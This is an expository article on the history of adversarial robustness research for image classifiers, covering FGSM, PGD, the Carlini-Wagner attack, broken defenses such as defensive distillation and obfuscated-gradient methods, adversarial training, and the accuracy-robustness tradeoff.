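# Attacks, broken defenses and adversarial training: the contest over adversarial robustness

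## How adversarial examples are found, and the first broken defenses (2013 to 2017)

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. For instance, the model might label an altered picture of a car as a cat, even though a person still sees the same car. Since 2013 researchers have proposed many defenses against such inputs, and other researchers have usually found attacks that defeat them.

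### Classifiers, attackers and test images

An image classifier takes a list of pixel intensities, usually scaled between 0 and 1, and passes them through a series of layers. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, giving class i the probability e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), and the model outputs the most probable class. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the correct class has a low probability, by computing the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The same calculation also gives the slope with respect to each pixel. These pixel slopes make up the input gradient, which an attacker can use to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel to increase the loss.

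The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Measuring a change requires a norm, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three in common use. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of a small color image by 8/255, the L∞ change is about 0.03, the L2 change is about 1.7, and the L0 change counts every pixel in the image. None of the three norms matches human perception exactly.

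Attackers also differ in what they know and what they want. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and defense, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, but a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget.

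Three datasets recur throughout this work. MNIST holds 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 color images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes, such as trucks, cats and airplanes. ImageNet is much harder, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change r, in the L2 norm, that would make a network give the image x + r a chosen label. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine, to minimize c times the size of r plus the loss for the chosen label, and adjusted the constant c until the label changed. The search succeeded on every image they tried. Random noise was far less harmful. On MNIST, 51% of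 digits were still classified correctly with noise strong enough to make them hardly readable, while none were with adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) reached a similar result from computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. They attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords in a file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but cannot safely remove them, so the attack followed the gradient of the detector's score while only increasing the counts. Adding five to ten keywords almost always got a file past a linear detector.

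Neural networks looked much more robust in the same test, but this was because their score was almost flat far from the boundary between the classes. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term that drew the file towards known harmless ones, the attack succeeded again. A failed attack may therefore mean only that the gradient was too small to follow. Three years later, researchers again mistook this kind of failure for robustness, on a larger scale.

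### The fast gradient sign method

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the model's weights and y is the correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each component of the input gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps and, after each one, moves the input back into the permitted region if it has left. PGD later became the standard attack for training robust models.

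The method grew out of an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. A linear model's score is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. With weights of ±0.01 and a limit of 8/255 on each change, the shift is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. That is enough to turn a score of +0.5 into −0.46 and reverse the decision, although no single input has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because most of its contributions cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.017.

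FGSM also worked on nonlinear models. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%.

They took this success as evidence that neural networks are too linear. The evidence since then is mixed. Modern networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the argument depends on an image and its adversarial counterpart lying on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed experimentally that they do not, and that the FGSM direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. But Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the logit of the target class rose almost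 linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true if many short pieces add up to a nearly straight slope.

### Transfer between models

An attacker does not always need the target model's gradient, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an image made to fool one model tends to fool others. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. After they enlarged the changes to the images by roughly 40%, examples made for one network caused a 43% error rate on a network trained on the other half. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate of about 3%.

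Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the measurement to models of different kinds, again on MNIST, and found that transfer was common but uneven. A decision tree, which has no gradient, misclassified 87.42% of the examples made for a logistic regression model. The deep network was the hardest to fool with examples made for other models, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the source model. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones, since an example rarely keeps its intended label on another model.

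Transfer makes black-box attacks possible. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, began with a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, and asked the victim model to label them. They trained a substitute model on those labels and used its gradients to create new images by shifting the existing ones in the directions where its output varied most. They had the victim label these too, and repeated the cycle. Finally, they ran an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute. A network hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting images, although the attackers had seen only its labels. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%.

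### Defensive distillation

One early defense seemed to stop attacks almost completely. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a technique for training a small network to imitate a larger one. Their version kept both networks the same size and worked as follows:

1. Train a first network with a modified softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature. A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes.
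2. Record the first network's probabilities for each training image. A badly written 7 might receive 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network on these probabilities in place of the original labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Papernot and colleagues hoped the softer labels would produce a smoother model, whose output changes little when the input changes little. Their measurements seemed to confirm this. At T = 100, the success rate of a targeted attack that alters a limited number of pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy dropped by less than 1.4 percentage points. The gradients that attackers rely on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which they took as a sign that the model was much less sensitive to changes in its input.

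The shrinkage had another cause. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. They measured a mean total logit size of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At temperature 1, the logits are no longer divided by 100. If the top logit leads the next by 4, the runner-up has a probability of roughly 2%. If the lead is 400, the probability is around 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The softmax is then saturated and the gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that depends on the gradient cannot start.

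Dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient solved this problem. With that and two other small changes, the attack made the network assign the attacker's chosen class to 96.4% of MNIST images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The defense had left the boundaries between classes about as close to the images as before and had only hidden the gradients leading to them.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

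Repairing one attack to beat one defense does not give a general test, and Carlini and Wagner set out to build attacks strong enough to serve as one. Their L2 attack looks for the smallest change δ that gives an image x the target label t. It minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where the first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the image towards the target class. The objective f compares logits:

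f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ₜ is the logit of the target class, and the inner maximum is the highest logit among all the other classes. The difference is positive until the target class has the highest logit, and then it becomes negative. κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the others before the attack stops widening the gap. At κ = 0 the image only just crosses into the target class, and larger values give adversarial examples that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

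Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimizes over the new variable w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid image, so the pixels don't need correcting after each step.

If the constant c is too small, the attack stays close to the original image but never changes the label. The attack does cross the boundary when c is too large, but it ends up further from the original than necessary. A binary search of 20 rounds, with up to 10,000 optimization steps in each, finds roughly the smallest c that works. Finally, the attack rounds the pixels to the 256 levels that an image file can hold.

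Carlini and Wagner made these choices after testing every combination of seven objectives and three ways of respecting the pixel limits on 1,000 instances. The best objective was better than the worst by a factor of three. Three of the objectives built on probabilities often failed. With the tanh variable and the hardest target class, they succeeded on only 17% to 24% of instances, while the logit objective succeeded on all of them. Probabilities barely change near the original image and then change very fast near the boundary, so no single c suits the whole path, whereas logits change more steadily. The handling of pixel limits mattered much less, and clipping the pixels after each step did about as well as tanh.

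There were also related attacks for the L0 and L∞ norms. All three attacks succeeded on 100% of images against defensively distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average L2 change was somewhat larger than for ordinary networks (2.2 against 1.76 on MNIST, and 0.60 against 0.33 on CIFAR-10), so distillation had some effect. But the temperature, which had appeared to control the strength of the defense, had practically no correlation with the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks. At κ = 40, MNIST examples made for an undefended network fooled the distilled one every time.

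An attack that finds an adversarial example at a certain distance proves that the model is no more robust than that, but a failed attack proves very little because a better one may succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true value. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which was hardly practical at the time for networks of any substantial size.

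### Ten detectors

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly had proved too difficult, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, against three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that a detector exists, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows its design but not its trained parameters.

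Six of the ten detectors were already much weaker than reported against the first attacker, because the attack was stronger than those in the original tests. One detector, which read the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, caught 99% of FGSM examples. It caught 81% of examples from the Carlini and Wagner attack, with false alarms on 28% of ordinary images.

Other detectors worked until the attacker took them into account. One defense trained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, and it caught 98.5% of those made for the undefended MNIST model. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended model directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. Where the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into a single function, with an extra output that was the largest whenever the detector flagged the input.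 They could then fool the classifier and avoid the detector by solving one optimization problem. An attacker without the trained parameters did nearly as well by training a similar model on other data and relying on adversarial examples to transfer from it.

The most resistant detector ran the network many times while randomly switching off some of its units, and flagged images on which the answers disagreed. The first attack designed against it failed, with 60% of the examples still detected, once again because the objective was badly scaled. A new objective, averaged over many fixed versions of the random network, raised the attack's success rate to 98%. On CIFAR-10, the defense made the necessary change to an image about five times larger, but the change was still invisible.

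A detector based on statistical components of the image worked on MNIST only because of a quirk in the dataset. The border pixels of MNIST images are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks changed them. On CIFAR-10, those components did not differ between normal and adversarial images.

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner had asked anyone proposing a defense to test it directly with a strong attack and to show that high-confidence examples made for an undefended model do not transfer to it. In their 2017 study, they added that the attack must be designed with the defense in mind and that testing on MNIST alone is not enough. Most of the papers behind the ten detectors had followed none of this advice. Seven of the ten had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those defenses before testing them.

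## Adversarial training and the defenses broken at ICLR 2018

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against a model during training and trains the model on them. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014 using FGSM, their single-step attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used a much stronger attack and stated exactly what the training should achieve. Unlike most defenses of the period, theirs held up when other researchers attacked it. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) still counted adversarial training among the most effective methods.

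### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues looked for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, E is the average over images x with labels y, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most ε to each pixel value. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. If the worst-case loss for an image is small enough, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it, so a good solution would also protect against attacks not yet invented.

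Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. Each step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget. For the L∞ norm this only means clipping each value. If a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale and ε is 8, PGD keeps it between 92 and 108. Unlike FGSM, PGD can change direction along the way.

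On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, the training loop worked as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Run seven PGD steps of size 2/255 against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, making new adversarial examples against the new weights.

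Each update therefore needs eight gradient calculations where ordinary training needs one. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the adversarial examples as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which examples are worst. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and an image has a single worst change δ*, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, so the training step can ignore the movement of δ*.

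Real networks violate these assumptions. They commonly include ReLU units, which output zero for every negative input, and max pooling units, which keep only the largest of several values. Both have kinks where the slope is undefined. PGD also finds only local maxima, which may fall short of the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues replied that training practically never lands exactly on a kink. They added that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the step still helps against an attacker confined to that region. In their experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

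They also concluded that when several changes to an image tie for the highest loss, the gradient at any one of them gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample. To see how it can fail, suppose two adversarial versions of an image have the same loss, and the slopes of the loss with respect to two weights are (1, 1) for the first version and (−2, 1) for the second. Following the first gradient, training lowers both weights by a small amount η. The first loss falls by 2η, but the second rises by η, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both losses.

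Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that takes several adversarial examples into account. On CIFAR-10 it initially improved robustness faster than PGD training, but PGD training still gave better results for networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, which rescales values between layers. Current theory does not explain why. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023) that if attacker and defender take turns choosing their best response, the process may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The case for adversarial training therefore rests mainly on experiments.

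### How strong PGD is

If PGD often missed much worse adversarial examples, training against it would give little protection. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget. PGD was therefore finding many different adversarial examples that were about equally bad.

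They conjectured from this that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients, would do much better than PGD. The evidence, which came from only ten images, cannot rule out a rare adversarial example with a far higher loss, but it suggests that gradient methods would have difficulty finding it.

### Results

The table gives the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network after three kinds of training, with ε = 8/255 for both attacks.

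| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples was more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, but it misclassified every PGD image. FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that the network had learned to recognize them. PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7.9 percentage points, and the resulting network correctly classified slightly less than half of the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

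Robustness also required larger networks. A simple boundary may separate two groups of points, but separating the whole regions around each point can take a much more complicated one. On MNIST, the smallest networks could learn the ordinary task, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer for every image. On CIFAR-10, making the layers of a PGD-trained network ten times wider raised its accuracy on clean images from 79.4% to 87.3%, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

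Results on MNIST were much better. At ε = 0.3, the network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which ran 100 PGD steps from each of 20 starting points. A weaker attack, with 40 steps from a single starting point, would have overstated the network's robustness, since accuracy under it was 93.2%. The network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of these cut off pixel values below a threshold, so small changes to dark pixels had no effect. This works well for digits that are mostly pure black and white but is unlikely to help with color photographs. When Mądry and colleagues built similar thresholds into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

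They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited other researchers to attack their models in two public contests, *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017). The best white-box attack on the MNIST network, submitted in August 2021, left its accuracy at 88.00%, compared with 89.62% under the PGD attack that opened the white-box leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack fell from 47.04% at the start to 44.71% by August 2018, and *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) put it at 44.04%. The original estimates were therefore slightly too high, but no attack came close to breaking either network.

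### Obfuscated gradients

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted Mądry and colleagues' paper and several other papers on defenses for its 2018 meeting. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested the nine of these papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security.

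Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. They kept attackers from getting a usable gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation had already hidden its gradients in a similar way. Athalye and colleagues described three ways that defenses obfuscate gradients and developed an attack for each.

Shattered gradients occur when part of the defense has no slope or a misleading one. Rounding pixel values has this effect, because the output stays constant and then jumps. Attackers get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defense to get the model's output but replaces the troublesome part with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Many defenses clean up an image before classifying it and return something close to the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning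 step had left the image unchanged. The approximation makes each step of the attack slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. If the attacker also uses the approximation to get the output, the attack often works badly or fails, because it no longer targets the real defense.

Defenses that randomly change the image or the network produce stochastic gradients. A gradient calculated for one random change may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) solves this by averaging the gradient over many random changes. If f is the classifier and t is a random transformation of the image x, the gradient of the average output E[f(t(x))] equals the average of the individual gradients, so an attacker can estimate it by sampling.

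Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long series of calculations before classifying the image. The gradient through the series is a product of many factors, and it shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large. A hundred factors of 0.5 give a product below 10⁻³⁰. Attackers can avoid the series by reparameterization. They write the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defense would leave unchanged, and then search over z. The gradient then passes only through h and the classifier.

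### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding shows how a defense can shatter gradients by accident. In *Thermometer Encoding* (2018), Buckman, Roy and colleagues wanted to make networks less linear, because Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on linearity. They replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.64, 0.66 and 0.69 all become 1111110000. The code jumps when the value crosses a threshold and is constant in between, so its slope is undefined at the thresholds and zero everywhere else.

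Ordinary PGD cannot work on such a code, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack for it and used it in adversarial training. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

Athalye and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples made for a different, adversarially trained network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%. This black-box attack did better than a white-box one, which should not happen. They applied BPDA, replacing each jump in the encoding with a ramp that begins at the threshold and rises steadily, to give the attack a usable gradient. At ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, the accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding did better, at close to 50%. Training against the weaker special attack had not prepared the network for a stronger one. With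 the encoding alone, accuracy fell to 0%.

### The nine defenses

The table lists each defense's accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues. Where a paper combined its defense with adversarial training, the figure is for the defense alone.

| Defense | Gradient problem | Test | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet, L2 | 0% |
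| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, L2 0.005 per pixel | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 47% |
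| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.015 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues counted the first six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partially broken.

The input transformations included cropping, JPEG compression and rebuilding an image from small patches of clean ones. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60% in the original tests. Some of these transformations are random, some have no usable slope and some have both properties, so the attack used EOT, BPDA or a combination. EOT alone broke random resizing and padding. The original paper had reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small set of fixed random patterns, and had called an attack over a larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with such an attack, even when they counted it as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

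The paper on local intrinsic dimensionality proposed detecting adversarial examples by their distances to neighboring images inside the network. Its authors did not intend the detector as a defense, but their own attempts to evade it had all failed. Athalye and colleagues made high-confidence adversarial examples to fool the classifier, without trying to evade the detector. At ε = 0.015, the detector classified 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

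PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both replace an image with a similar one that a generative model considers natural. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN was harder to break. It searches for the closest image that its generator can produce, and Athalye and colleagues used reparameterization to find adversarial examples among the generator's own images. A perfect search would have left these unchanged, but the actual search was imprecise and changed them enough to spoil the attack. BPDA then succeeded on only 45% of images. In the 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense*, Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues searched among the generator's images for adversarial examples that still worked after small random disturbances. This cut Defense-GAN's accuracy from a claimed 96% to 3% under the same budget.

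The attack on stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off some of a network's units, contained a mistake. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, reported that the attackers had rebuilt the defense without a step that averages the output over many runs. Against the correct version, the original attack succeeded less than half the time, even after 10,000 iterations. Adversarial examples made for the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, so Dhillon and Carlini used BPDA, taking the gradients from that network while still checking each result against the real defense. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The defense was still broken, but the mistake had made it look weaker than it was. Dhillon and Carlini discovered the mistake only because both groups had published their code.

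Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' defense below what the paper reported, and they found no sign of obfuscated gradients. They also could not refute the claims for cascade adversarial training, a variant that reuses adversarial examples made for an earlier model, but those claims were much weaker than the results of ordinary adversarial training, which kept more than 70% accuracy at the same budget of 0.015. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network brought no further improvement. Athalye and colleagues noted that adversarial training had proved difficult on ImageNet, and that training against L∞ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of changes.

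### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make researchers suspect obfuscated gradients:

1. A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, as with thermometer encoding.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images. Such an attack could replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed. Against the strongest version of Defense-GAN, its authors' unlimited attack had succeeded less than 5% of the time.
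4. Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
5. A larger budget does not give the attacker more successes.

They also repeated Carlini and Wagner's advice to design an attack against each defense, and added that this adaptive attack should come after the defense is final. Making an attack slower does not count as robustness, because adversarial examples that take ten seconds to find instead of one still exist.

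Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case, but many later papers treated their absence as proof that a defense was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested parametric noise injection, a defense that had passed all five checks. It adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how much to add. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, one version appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradients over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the noise. They recommended adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but warned that even this might miss some cases.

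## The cost in accuracy and the turn to provable guarantees (2018 onwards)

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 7.9 percentage points, and it gave no proof that a stronger attack would fail. Some researchers then asked whether robust models have to be less accurate, while others built classifiers whose robustness they could prove.

### A problem in which robustness must cost accuracy

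Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

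Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.95, a classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time, while the strong feature hardly changes. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) against this attacker. For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

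The limit arises because some attacked inputs look exactly like clean inputs from the other class. After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong label, but the strong feature is still right in 95% of cases. Clean inputs from the other class have the same combination of features in the 5% of cases where their strong feature is wrong. A classifier that relies on the strong feature for this combination gets the attacked inputs right and the clean ones wrong. With 99% clean accuracy, it can be wrong on only 1% of clean inputs, which is one fifth of that 5%. It can therefore be right on at most one fifth of the 95%, or 19% of attacked inputs.

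The conflict lies in the data distribution, so more training data would not help. A classifier can reach at most 95% robust accuracy, which it does by ignoring the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that ordinary training of a linear classifier can produce more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, whereas adversarial training reaches 95% on both.

Their experiments on real images only partly matched this account. With few training images, especially on MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and on the full datasets, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

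### Non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues called the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether real images contain non-robust features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered training images slightly so that a network assigned them to different classes, then relabeled the images with those classes. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these images classified many ordinary test images correctly.

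The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help identify the classes in unaltered images. This may explain transfer, because networks trained separately on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns. The experiment showed that such patterns are useful, but not that an accurate classifier needs them.

### Objections to the tradeoff

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, objected that the attacker in Tsipras and colleagues' problem can change the true class of the input. With the numbers above, someone who knew the whole distribution would give odds of more than three million to one that a typical attacked input with a correct strong feature belonged to the other class. If the class has changed, the classifier is not making a mistake. The theorem counts its answer as a mistake because the theorem keeps the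 original label, as people do when they judge a photograph that has changed invisibly.

Stutz and colleagues then studied where adversarial examples lie relative to real images, assuming that the images of each class form a thin surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible pixel values. On a synthetic set of letters whose surface they knew exactly, ordinary adversarial examples left it at almost a right angle. They also found adversarial examples on the surface, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail. These resembled ordinary test errors, and training on them improved clean accuracy. For a given network and training method, more training data improved accuracy without reducing robustness to ordinary attacks.

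Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets by finding the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance was 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images. The usual perturbation budget is only 0.031, so two images of different classes could not become identical even if both were changed by that amount. The other datasets also had enough separation, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

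Yang and colleagues proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is both accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible member. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so its classification does not change.

Building this classifier requires every possible image of each class, which nobody has. The proof therefore gives little indication of whether a network can learn such a classifier from 50,000 examples, and the distances between available images don't rule out closer pairs elsewhere. But the measurements cast doubt on Tsipras and colleagues' problem, in which the classes overlap, as a model of these datasets. Yang and colleagues instead blamed the loss of accuracy on current training methods. The most robust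 networks they tested had much lower accuracy on test images than on training images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved both clean and robust accuracy.

### The measured cost

Whatever its cause, the loss of accuracy has persisted. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 models on four lists of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, with that of models trained without any defense. One baseline was the best ordinary model on the same dataset, and another was an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the average differences in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

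| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Against best ordinary model | Against similar architecture | Against identical architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

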